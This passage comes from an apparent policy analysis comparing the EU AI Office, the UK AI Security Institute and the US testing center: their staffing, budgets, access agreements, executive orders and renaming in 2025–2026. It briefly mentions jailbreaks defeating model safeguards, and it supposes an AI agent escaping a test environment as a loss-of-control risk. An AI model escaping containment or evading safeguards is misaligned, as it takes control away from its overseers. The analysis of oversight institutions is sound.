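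The complaint about inherited structure has held up best. Petropoulos expected the Office to be more bureaucratic because it grew out of existing EU bodies and a regulatory agenda that predated ChatGPT. Transformer's account of the Office's hiring in 2025 supports this. Staff had to be EU citizens, and there was informal pressure to balance nationalities. Recruitment took months, and some candidates accepted other jobs in the meantime. Advertised salaries ran from about $55,000 to $120,000, whereas technical staff at leading AI companies can earn millions. AISI could pay more than ordinary civil service rates and hire people of almost any nationality for many technical jobs. By August 2025, AISI had around 250 staff, about 90 of them technical, and at least two people had left the Office to join it.

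Singapore also gave the role to an existing centre, which had already tested a frontier model, according to the same CFG brief, so inheriting an existing organisation can't fully explain the Office's difficulties. The Commission's personnel rules seem to have hindered the Office more than its age did.

The Commission's decision of January 2024 gave the Office the task of developing tools and benchmarks to evaluate general-purpose models. Another premise, that the Commission gave the Office its "Safety Institute duties" only when governments announced the Network in May 2024, is therefore right about the label but less accurate about the work. The order of events also shows little unless the Office does the later job badly, because bodies often take on jobs that their founders didn't plan.

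To show that it did, Petropoulos compared the Office's early progress with that of its American and British counterparts. More than 104 days after its launch, the Office had neither a head of its safety unit nor a chief scientist. The American institute had hired Paul Christiano as head of AI safety within 74 days, and the British team had published a progress report after 81. The comparison was a little unfair, since the British team had started as a taskforce with a prime minister's personal backing. But later events made the Office look worse. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but both that post and the post of head of the safety unit were still empty the following autumn. The Commission announced Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as the adviser at the end of July 2026, about 26 months after the launch and days before enforcement began.

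The Office had done better at hiring below that level. Its early safety staff included the kinds of people that other institutes hire, such as Jan Brauner from Oxford and the research organisation RAND, Simon Möller from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the British institute.

The evaluation unit's 36 people may not be enough. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 that the compliance and safety units needed at least 200 staff between them. A report by Pour Demain, which Lawfare cites, recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The evaluation unit looks small next to either figure, particularly as its staff may have to deal with developers' lawyers as well as test their models.

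The Oxford brief by Thurnherr and colleagues appeared in March 2025, six months after Petropoulos's argument and well over a year before enforcement began. It treats the Office and the British institute as counterparts with overlapping mandates, and compares them function by function:

| Function | UK institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Supports and monitors the application of rules | No | Yes |
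| Develops ways to evaluate general-purpose models | Yes, for the most advanced abilities | Yes, including for models with systemic risk |
| Evaluates models' capabilities | Yes, demonstrated | Yes, expected |
| Watches for unforeseen risks | Yes | Yes |
| Investigates possible infringements | No | Yes |
| Takes part in the Network | Yes | Yes |

The two bodies share four of the six functions, and only the Office has the other two, because it is a regulator. On this evidence, the Office has an institute's tasks plus a regulator's. But the comparison relies on what the Office is expected to do. By March 2025 it had carried out no technical evaluations, while AISI had evaluated 16 models.

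That has changed slightly. The Office ran cybersecurity tests in the Network's third joint exercise, using tasks that others had designed. It also invited bids for outside technical help with AI safety, including one contract for evaluating the safety and security of AI agents. It has far stronger rights of access than AISI but has shown much less of what it can do with them. As of December 2026, the Office can fairly be called an AI safety institute because of its tasks and designation, though its achievements so far make it a fairly weak one.

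Thurnherr and colleagues expected the difference in powers to affect how closely the AI Office and AISI could work together. They suggested that the two test models jointly after release, use shared definitions of an incident, and recognize each other's results, but keep evaluations separate where these depend on sensitive information or special access to a model. AISI receives confidential material from companies that cooperate voluntarily. A developer might show AISI a weakness that it would rather not show the AI Office, which can fine it, and would want to know whether AISI might share the material with the AI Office.

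Petropoulos proposed leaving enforcement to the Office and giving its safety research to a new institution, perhaps a European laboratory for AI modelled on CERN, the physics centre near Geneva. The Act allows something like this. Under Article 92 the Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, and the 2026 procedural rules require it to check an expert's ownership, management and staff, so the expert can evidently be an organisation. A separate laboratory could run the tests while the Commission kept the power to act on the results. The Office would still need enough good scientists to challenge the laboratory's findings, and would recruit them under the same personnel rules.

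## Access by consent or by law: should the tester also be the regulator?

A European laboratory of the kind Petropoulos proposed would have the Commission's legal powers to back its testing. Most institutes have no such powers. If a developer keeps a model's weights private, these institutes can test only what the developer agrees to show them before release.

### What a voluntary agreement covers

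OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first American agreements in August 2024. Each promised the US institute access to its major new models before and after public release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for Congress. The briefing points out that the agreements did not provide for telling the public anything about the tests and left out the other frontier developers.

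The second gap narrowed on 5 May 2026, when Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes testing before release, assessment afterwards and joint research. Developers often hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. Staff from other agencies can take part, and the work can take place in classified facilities. By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. It had also renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the commerce secretary's instructions and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan.

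Later that month, a government web page about the three new agreements disappeared. Neither the Commerce Department nor the White House had given a reason when Reuters reported the story (carried by ARY News as *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*).

NIST mentions no minimum period for testing and no duty to act on what the testers find. It expects the agreements to lead to "voluntary product improvements". If Tamarack, the invented developer of Larch, were American and had signed such an agreement, it could send Larch to the center a month before launch or two days before. It could also send an early version and keep training the model afterward. If Tamarack then ignored a bad result, any further action would have to come from another agency with the legal power to take it.

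A company can also stay out. Hale (2026), in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*, reported that in June 2026 OpenAI, Google and others were submitting their models, but Meta had not yet signed. The White House responded by publicly calling on Meta to join.

In Britain, the dispute has been over whether companies kept their word. Politico reported in April 2024 that companies had held models back from the UK institute, and the institute denied it. To judge who was right, an outsider would need to know which models each company had ready and which it handed over. The institute had tested more than 30 systems by the end of 2025, so it clearly had considerable access by then, but that total doesn't show how many tests came before release or which models the institute asked for and didn't get.

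### Executive Order 14409

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was too good at finding and exploiting security flaws to release publicly. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that set up a second route for government testing, separate from the center's agreements and limited to cyber capabilities. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a procedure with four parts:

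1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop a classified set of benchmarks for what models can do in cyberattack and defence. They have to consult NIST, the US center's parent agency, but NIST does not lead.
2. The director of the NSA decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", after consulting CISA and White House officials.
3. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building is covered. If so, it can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners".
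4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, with the aim of strengthening critical infrastructure before attackers get the same tools.

The 30 days therefore end at the release to partners, and the public may have to wait longer. Trump rejected an earlier draft that allowed 90 days over fears that it would stifle innovation, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

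The order also states that it authorises no mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models. As Just Security explains, the president could lawfully have created a permit system only under an existing statute, which the order does not rely on, or a new one from Congress. Tamarack could therefore decline to take part, or it could take part, be told that Larch was dangerous, and release it on the thirty-first day. The Brennan Center notes that nobody knows what happens if the testers haven't finished by then, or if they and the developer disagree about a fix.

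The NSA's role has drawn a different complaint. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the same official sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, with no qualified outsider to catch mistakes. Secrecy makes this worse. Testers have good reasons to hide their questions, but those reasons don't justify the government hiding the rules of the process.

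The White House has hidden those too. On 3 August an official announced that the framework was complete but would not reveal its contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day officials went through it with selected companies. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among them. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House planned to show the details only to companies that took part. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) did report one detail, that the framework does not cover open models.

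CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September, and Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) reported the same on 13 October. Conner could not establish which models the framework covered, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question matters a great deal to the Network because the developers whose models the British institute most needs to see are mostly American. A US nondisclosure rule could end the institute's early access even if no company wanted to withdraw.

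### Two weeks in June

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the US government showed that it could act without a developer's consent. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control arm, directed Anthropic to suspend access by any foreign national to Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5, and Anthropic had to pull both models. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that the trigger was apparently a tip from Amazon about a jailbreak, a way round the safeguards, and that the decision did not rest on any formal testing or agreed threshold. Anthropic called the government's actions overblown and without technical basis, according to KEYT.

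On 26 June OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the government had asked for the limited launch. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes the request as pressure. The government cleared a broad launch in July.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, argues that the programme is now "voluntary" in name only, because every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic. This seems right about the pressure on developers, but "licensing" may imply more process than there was. An applicant for a licence normally knows the criteria and can appeal a refusal. Anthropic had no criteria to meet beforehand and no test result to dispute. Both cases also came before the framework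 was finished, so they don't show how the government behaves now that it has a procedure.

### The argument for keeping them apart

Araujo and colleagues prefer that institutes leave regulation to other agencies. Their argument rests on several premises, each of which can now be roughly tested against the American record.

At least for closed models, a tester needs things it can't get for itself, such as an unreleased model or a version without safeguards.

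The argument assumes that a company will share more of these things with a body that can't punish it. Some evidence supports this. By May 2026 five leading developers had agreed to let the US center test their models, although it has no power over them, and they were handing over versions with the safeguards off. But Araujo and colleagues themselves suspect that companies cooperate partly because the government could otherwise bring in tougher rules. If so, it helps if the tester can't punish companies but another part of government could regulate them.

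A tester inside a government may also be unable to keep a developer's disclosures confidential. Officials from other agencies can take part in the center's evaluations, so a developer that shows the center a weakness has to assume that agencies with regulatory powers may hear about it.

Better evidence would come from comparing what one developer gave two bodies about the same model. OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered documents to the EU AI Office, which can fine them, and the Office found these insufficient. Nobody has published what the same companies gave the British institute about the same incidents, so it is impossible to tell whether fear of fines made them hold back. Another comparison is between the American center's access before and after the June 2026 action against Anthropic. All five American agreements predate that action. If companies became warier afterwards, the center's access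 should have shrunk. The figure of 40 evaluations dates from May, so a later figure would help show whether it did.

The American record counts against the next premise, that a tester without powers can stay clear of politics. The center had no regulatory powers during any of the events described here. Its director, Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, was out after four days in the job, according to Tom's Hardware. Gizmodo, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, wrote that in June some officials thought the executive order gave a new group the work that the center was already doing, and that the center's freedom to publish its findings was in doubt. By November the center had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), although it still put out draft guidance. Some of its staff had also started reporting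 informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

A defender of separation can reply that regulatory powers would have made things worse. The James Madison Institute, which favours voluntary testing, predicts that any regulatory choke point will become a political tool for whichever administration inherits it. The treatment of Anthropic makes this worry concrete. In February the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to drop contract terms limiting the use of its models in mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and a federal judge found the label unconstitutional. The export-control order came four months later. Allies of the administration deny that the two are connected, but a company in Anthropic's position could hardly be sure.

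This is a strong argument against giving a government loosely defined power to block models, but a weaker one for keeping that power away from testers. In June the power belonged to a separate bureau in the same department as the center, and that bureau used it without waiting for a formal test. If the law had required a test first, Anthropic would have had a result to challenge.

Separating the tester from the regulator also depends on someone else acting on the tester's findings. Araujo and colleagues expect institutes to advise regulators about risks and how to reduce them. That works if a regulator has relevant powers and some obligation to consider their advice. The United States has no regulator for frontier models in general, and its export-control officials had no known obligation to consult the center.

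### The argument for combining them

Araujo and colleagues also set out the case for combining the two jobs. An agency that both tests and regulates could write rules that are technically sounder and better suited to the industry, and outside experts would have one place to take their advice. If Anthropic is right that the June order had no technical basis, the order is an example of what can go wrong when the jobs are separate, though Anthropic is not a neutral source. But the EU's AI Office has the legal powers and is short of testers, so a government that combines the jobs still has to hire people with the expertise.

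Another argument is that a company can withdraw its consent, though there is no well-documented case of a developer cancelling an agreement with an institute. The only party known to have reopened the American agreements is the government, after a change of administration. Some companies, however, have not joined at all, and others have joined on terms that leave much out. The Congressional Research Service warns that the order's framework will have gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks.

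The most serious argument concerns *regulatory capture*, which happens when a public body comes to serve the industry it is supposed to oversee. Even without bribes, a tester that depends on a company's goodwill may soften a finding or delay publishing it, perhaps without noticing, because an annoyed company can stop sharing its models. Araujo and colleagues mention a further worry, that voluntary testing may reduce the appetite for effective regulation, since ministers can point to the tests as proof that they are doing something.

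If depending on companies for access had biased the institutes, they should be gentler with companies that can refuse it. The published work only partly fits this. The US center was blunt about the weaknesses of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's models, which it could download without permission, while its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for publishing results. The British institute reported how quickly its experts defeated two companies' safeguards without naming either system. It did name OpenAI, however, when two of the company's models broke through the institute's hardest cyber range, which an institute afraid of losing access would probably not have done.

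The silences also have possible explanations other than capture. An institute may have to protect trade secrets or classified methods, and an American agency has its own reasons to publicise the faults of Chinese models. To settle the matter, someone would have to compare the private reports with the published ones, and no one outside the governments and companies involved seems to have done that.

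There are clearer signs of industry influence higher up. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had left his post as White House AI adviser in March, reportedly helped delay the executive order and dropped his opposition once the review window had been cut from 90 days to 30. Tech Policy Press had already objected that a review body designed with the companies it reviews would lack independence. The framework's secrecy may also help the largest developers, because small firms can't prepare for rules they haven't read. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition from left and right wanted the framework published, and that the preview had largely left out open-source developers.

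But the companies were trying to influence people with power, as companies do in most industries, and none of this happened because a tester needed access. Legal powers make a tester less dependent on any one company's goodwill, but they also give companies more reason to try to capture it, especially if it can fine them. Araujo and colleagues suggest transparency as a protection, which is sensible whichever model a government chooses. The United States spent much of 2026 moving away from transparency.

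### Dividing the powers differently

A regulator's job involves four separate powers that a government can give to different bodies: getting access to a model, setting the threshold for danger, judging whether a model crosses it, and deciding what happens next. A tester could hold some of these powers without the others, so it may be a mistake to treat "regulator" as a single job.

The case for giving the tester a legal right of access seems fairly strong. Without one, it can't test a model whose developer refuses, and it has to worry about offending the developers who agree. The case for also letting it impose penalties is weaker, because another body can do that, provided the law makes that body consider the test results and explain its decision. The drawback of a right of access is that companies that now volunteer information might hand over only what the law named, and the tester would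 lose informal warnings that no statute could list. Only the institutes and the companies know how much the institutes learn this way.

Two proposals from the Federation of American Scientists divide the work in other ways. Liu would bring in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors under the executive order, and leave the final decision with the government. The centres' contracts restrict work for other clients, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. Liu accepts that this would add time and expense. The added time could be a problem because only 30 days are available.

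*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, goes further and proposes leaving the audits to accredited private firms. A federal clearinghouse would choose the auditor for each job, so a developer could no longer hire the one it expected to be most lenient. Garcia and Siegel Singh prefer this partly because they think recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent. But the industry fees that fund the scheme would be opt-in, so a developer that didn't want an auditor could presumably decline to pay and stay out.

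Only Congress could prevent developers from opting out. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, one of the proposals that the Congressional Research Service lists, would require evaluation of certain models before release.

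## Money, staff and place in government

If Congress did make evaluations compulsory, the US center would be the obvious body to carry them out, but it is small. It gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to an Associated Press report that ABC News carried in November 2026. That ratio roughly matches the budgets both governments had planned, but it is hard to derive from the comparisons in circulation, which use very different kinds of sums for the two countries.

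### Why the published budgets don't compare

A table in CFG's 2024 brief on the Network lists funding of £100 million for the UK, $10 million for the US, €46.5 million for the EU and $37 million for Singapore, and marks Japan and France as "unclear". The EU figure is about five times the US one, but the two aren't directly comparable. The US figure was a single year's allocation, while the EU figure was a one-off sum for setting up the EU AI Office, which the Commission took from existing budgets. That sum also had to cover the whole Office, including the units that don't work on safety.

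Singapore's $37 million is a S$50 million grant from 2022. It paid to set up the Digital Trust Centre, which the government made its AI safety institute two years later. CFG didn't know how much of the grant was left by 2024. Canada's C$50 million is the federal budget's total for the five years from 2024 to 2029, an average of C$10 million a year.

Australia committed A$29.9 million when it announced its institute in November 2025. The personal blog hey.paris calls this a fraction of the UK's £100 million, but the British sum was initial funding for a taskforce whose job included getting AI into public services.

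The table gives the latest figure for each of these bodies, with its date.

| Body | Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| UK institute | £60 million a year, 2026/27 to 2029/30 | Planned research and development budget |
| UK institute | £120 million, announced October 2026 | Addition to that budget, period not given |
| US center | $10 million a year, as of November 2026 | Annual allocation |
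| EU AI Office | €46.5 million, 2024 | One-off setup money for the whole Office |
| Canada's institute | C$50 million, 2024 to 2029 | Five-year total |
| Singapore's institute | S$50 million, 2022 | Setup grant for the centre that later took on the role |
| Australia's institute | A$29.9 million, November 2025 | Commitment to a new institute |

Only the British and American rows are much use for judging what a body can spend in 2026. The European, Canadian and Singaporean figures are better evidence of how those bodies started.

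### Where the British figure comes from

CFG's table lists the British institute's funding as "100 million GBP, funding secured until 2030". This appears to mean that the institute had £100 million to last until then, which would be less than £17 million a year over the six financial years from 2024/25 to 2029/30.

The Associated Press comparison, in which $10 million is one-eighth of the British budget, implies a much larger budget of about $80 million a year. That is about £60 million at the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which converted £120 million to $161 million in October 2026.

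In its spending plans, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025), the institute's parent ministry at the time, allocated it £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years. The Associated Press ratio fits this official plan almost exactly, and the natural reading of the 2024 table is too low by a factor of more than three.

CFG's table mistakenly gives 2030 as the end date for the UK's initial investment of over £100 million. According to CFG's own text, that date applies to a separate promise to keep annual funding at its 2024/25 level.

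Most people saw the figure of £240 million when the government announced its Spending Review in June 2025, which is the same money as the £60 million a year, added up over four years. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported the £240 million as the institute's share of £2 billion for carrying out the government's AI action plan.

DSIT asked readers to treat its figures as a guide, since it may move money between years and programmes. The figures cover planned research and development spending and show the institute's budget as a single total, not split between salaries, computing and grants to outside researchers. DSIT says the funding is enough to maintain current operations, although £60 million is 9% less than the institute had in 2025/26, before accounting for inflation.

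HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) then promised the institute an additional £120 million for testing, research and developing technical standards, without specifying a period. If the government spread the money evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, the institute's total funding would be £100 million a year, roughly thirteen times what the US center gets.

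The same package included £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which OpenAI and Anthropic will support with up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The institute also studies biological risks, but the lab is a separate project, so neither sum counts towards the institute's total.

### What the money buys

AISI had more than 100 technical staff by mid-2026, up from about 90 in August 2025. Its 2025/26 budget works out at £264,000 for each of its roughly 250 total staff, far more than a typical British public-sector salary, even at the higher rates AISI can pay. Much of the money not spent on salaries presumably goes on computing and outside research.

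AISI's technical staff are better compared with the EU AI Office's evaluation unit, which had 36 people in August 2026, than with the whole Office. The Office's total of more than 125 includes staff who run programmes on health, robotics and innovation.

The Associated Press describes the US center only as "tiny", but figures in *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, a proposal from the Federation of American Scientists, allow a rough estimate of its staff. For comparison, the proposal cites the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre that Carnegie Mellon University runs for the Defense Department with about 700 staff and an annual budget of about $130 million. That is about $186,000 per person, so $10 million would support about 54 people at the same rate. The center may employ more or fewer, since other agencies can lend it staff and companies may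 give it free access to models, but it can hardly match AISI on $10 million.

More money would be of limited help to the center, because federal rules restrict how quickly it can hire and how much it can pay. FAS writes that new PhDs who join AI companies often earn twice the pay cap for most government workers, and that senior researchers earn at least five times the cap. Some also own shares in their employers, which makes them harder for the government to hire.

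FAS proposes avoiding these rules by setting up a new federally funded research and development center. Such a center works for a government agency over the long term, but an outside organisation runs it and hires the staff. The best-known example is NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which the California Institute of Technology manages. Ideally, the agency decides what it wants to find out and the center decides how. FAS proposes either a full-size center or a prototype with dozens of researchers and support staff. The existing center would stay in government and oversee the work.

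Even the prototype would cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year, several times the existing center's allocation. Recent centers of this kind have taken about 18 months to set up, which is a long time when a leading model can fall behind in six. They also remain under some political control. Congress would still have to fund them regularly, and FAS acknowledges complaints that the Energy Department's closer oversight of its own laboratories turned into micromanagement.

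### Places in government

Governments have put these bodies in quite different places, which affects whom each body can hire, whose priorities it shares and who sees its results first.

The US center is part of NIST, a standards agency within the Commerce Department. NIST is well suited to work on measurement, and it already had procedures for publishing drafts and collecting comments. But the commerce secretary, who is responsible for the center, is also responsible for promoting American business.

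Japan's institute is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, whose name suggests a different aim from finding faults in AI systems. Singapore's is based at a university, and its parent body is the government's media and communications authority. France's 2024 evaluation centre drew on the computer science institute Inria and the national measurement laboratory LNE. Such a partnership gives testers specialists they don't have to recruit, but they may need approval from both managements to change direction.

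The EU AI Office is part of a Commission department, and until the summer of 2026 Britain's AISI was similarly a directorate of the science ministry. The 2025 Spending Review seemed to indicate that AISI would become more independent of government. *Government to invest over £2 billion in the UK's AI ecosystem*, a summary by the law firm Osborne Clarke, said the £240 million would go to the institute "as it separates from the government to become an arm's length body". Ministers set the aims of an arm's-length body, but its own management runs it from day to day.

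The UK's AI Security Institute ended up closer to ministers. In July 2026, after Andy Burnham became prime minister and rearranged the ministries, a minister told Parliament that the institute would join the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, Computer Weekly reported. The government now lists it as part of the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the other departments.

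The AI Security Institute's leaders have good access to the centre of government. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung would also be security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce. On 29 November the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote directly to Burnham, whose office published the letter the next day. As a directorate of the science ministry, the institute would normally have gone through that ministry's secretary of state.

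### Which of them a minister could close

The EU AI Office is the clearest example of a body with a basis in law. The Commission could probably rename the Office or merge it with another unit, but the EU would have to amend the AI Act to end the Office's work.

Ministers created the British institute without an act of Parliament, so a prime minister who can move it to the Cabinet Office in one reshuffle could also close it in the next. Ministers have shown little interest in passing such an act. In July 2025 a member of Parliament asked whether the AI Security Institute would get statutory powers, and the minister, Feryal Clark, replied that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use. Three months later, in reply to a House of Lords question about whether the institute would take on binding regulatory functions, Baroness Lloyd stressed its commitment to rigorous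 research.

The American institute began with an announcement by the Commerce Department, and the commerce secretary later gave it a new name and mission without waiting for Congress. Congress has some control over the center through NIST's budget, which it sets one year at a time. The center could therefore lose its funding even if the president wanted to keep it.

Singapore's government could give the role of institute to another organisation, but the university centre that now holds it would go on doing research.

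hey.paris argues that the US institute "collapsed because it existed at executive discretion", and that Australia should therefore give its own institute a basis in legislation. "Collapsed" is too strong for a body that had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. The advice is still sensible, because a government that wanted to end a statutory institute would have to defend the decision in the legislature.

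A statute wouldn't solve every problem, though. The EU AI Office had one and still went without a lead scientific adviser for about two years. Unless it also covers money, appointments and publication, a law can keep a body in existence while its budget shrinks, its best people leave and its reports go unpublished.

### The US center in 2026

The center lost two directors in four months. Collin Burns left in April after four days. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Nobody gave a reason (Collins, 2026, *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned*). In November the center still had no permanent director, and the head of NIST was also doing the job.

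Its reporting line also became harder to follow. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays reporting by The Information, in about April Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to help manage the center. In October the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said there had been coordination problems with Commerce and the center's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House made decisions about AI.

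Four weeks later, the Associated Press described a looser arrangement, citing two former officials who said the White House link was informal and recent. It isn't clear whether the three officials ever moved. The center's staff formally answer to the head of NIST and, above that, to Lutnick, but some also answer informally to the White House. In October, Trump named the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, to coordinate AI policy across the government. If one of these people stopped a report, an outsider would have trouble finding out which.

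### What the center stopped publishing

In June 2026 the administration reportedly told the center to stop issuing public reports on what leading AI models can do. Hsiao (2026) described the order in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, citing *The Wall Street Journal*. By August members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped. In November the Associated Press made the broader claim that the center had "stopped publishing its research".

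But NIST published guidance on control incidents in October and the center's draft on measuring uplift in November. This is consistent with the halt if it covers test results but not advice on method, since neither document has to include a particular company's test results. If so, the Associated Press's wording is a little too broad and the June wording is about right.

The center's assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 doesn't entirely fit with the reported order. It came out in July, a month after the order, and included scores for models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Officials may have made an exception for reports on Chinese models, which tend to suit the administration, or the order may have taken time to have its full effect. Both explanations are guesses, because the order is not public.

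The pause matters even if the center is still testing as much as before. The Associated Press compares the center with the federal agency that crash-tests cars and publishes the data so that people can see how well a car protects its passengers. Without the center's results, people outside the government have to rely on what developers publish about their own models, on private testers and on AISI. They also can't check whether the center follows the advice it gives to others.

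FAS expects a public laboratory to attract researchers who would accept lower pay for the freedom to choose important problems and publish what they find. A center that can't publish could also find it harder to hire, because it would lose one of its few advantages over AI companies.

Some secrecy may be legitimate. A report on a model's hacking ability could show criminals which model to use, and the administration reportedly linked the halt to national security. But the White House has been secretive about its procedures as well as its results. Cairncross's office declined to release key documents about the government's framework for testing models, despite an agreement in September with a non-profit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The center's leaders were due to report to Cairncross and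 one other official.

### Is it bad to be close to the White House?

Critics fear that a center reporting to the White House will alter or play down findings that embarrass the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that the public is best served by nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. Accurate reporting of findings matters more because the administration relies heavily on companies' goodwill. In September Trump asked the leading developers for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, without explaining how the government would know whether they were doing it.

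The worry became more concrete on 19 August, when the Commerce Department removed a ban on political interference from its scientific integrity policy, along with commitments against suppressing, delaying or altering data, according to a letter to Lutnick published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). The letter is mainly about economic and census statistics, but the policy applies to all the department's agencies. A second letter, from the Office of Senator Wyden (2026), names NIST among the agencies whose data people rely on to be unbiased. Both letters come from critics of the administration. The change took away a rule that the center's scientists might have used to object, though it can't have caused the halt in publication, which came two months earlier.

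The opposite view is that closeness to the White House would give the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The argument about prominence has some merit. Officials might have asked for a formal test before acting against Anthropic in June if the center's director had been well known at the White House. The center also risks becoming irrelevant where it is, since the June executive order gave the leading roles to other agencies. The argument about money is weaker. The center's allocation was still $10 million in November, about seven months after Lutnick invited Kratsios and Cairncross in, and even OpenAI had asked policymakers to give it more.

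Britain is a partial comparison. AISI moved to the centre of government in July and was promised £120 million in October. That timing seems to fit the optimists' view, but models from OpenAI and Anthropic had caused security incidents between the two events, and ministers might have provided the money wherever the institute was located.

Britain's AISI has continued to publish results on named models since the move, including OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, so working close to a head of government doesn't by itself stop a tester from reporting. It seems to matter more that British ministers have let AISI publish, while the Trump administration reportedly told the center to stop. No statute would prevent a future prime minister from telling AISI to stop too.

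## When the name and the mandate change

The politicians who can fund, move or silence an institute can also rename it. Between February 2025 and autumn 2026, the British institute and the Network each changed names once, and the American institute changed names twice. None of the new names contains the word "safety". Someone who read only the names might conclude that governments had lost interest in safety.

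A government can change an institute's name, its written mandate (the list of tasks it is given), or its daily work, meaning which models the staff test, for what dangers, and who hears the results. Any of these can change without the others. When the Trump administration reportedly told the US center in June 2026 to stop publishing reports on leading models, it changed the daily work a great deal but not the written mandate, which had never promised publication. That autumn the center got a new name but kept almost the same mandate.

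### Safety and security

Security usually means protection against someone who intends harm, while safety means protection against harm from any cause. A criminal using a model to write malware is both a security and a safety problem. A chatbot that gives a sick person bad advice is a safety problem with no attacker, and so is a model that marks down job applicants from one ethnic group. TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* makes a similar distinction, counting chatbots' misinformation and AI's effects on society as safety issues but not security issues.

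Loss of control resembles both an accident and an attack. If an agent breaks out of a test environment without being told to, the escape looks like an accident because there was no enemy behind it. But the people trying to contain the agent have to treat it much like an intruder, which is why so much of the American advice on control incidents is ordinary cybersecurity. A government that prefers the word "security" can therefore keep working on this risk, as both Britain and the United States have.

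"Safety" also had a narrower meaning in this field than in everyday speech. The "safety-focused" trait in Araujo and colleagues' definition was mainly about frontier models, and biased hiring software was never central to it, so an institute can drop the word and keep most of what the definition meant by it. The distinction between "safety" and "security" is also partly specific to English. French *sécurité* can mean either, so the name of France's institute doesn't show which one its founders meant.

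### What Britain changed

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed the British institute on 14 February 2025 at the Munich Security Conference, days after an AI summit in Paris. *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the government's press release, said the new name would reflect a focus on serious risks "with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The government also gave an economic reason, which was that a "revitalised" institute would raise public confidence in AI and so lead people to use it more.

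The institute gained a criminal misuse team, which works with the Home Office, the interior ministry. One of the team's first subjects was how to stop people using AI to make images of child sexual abuse. In a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) added an instruction for the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". AISI has since tested several Chinese open-weight models.

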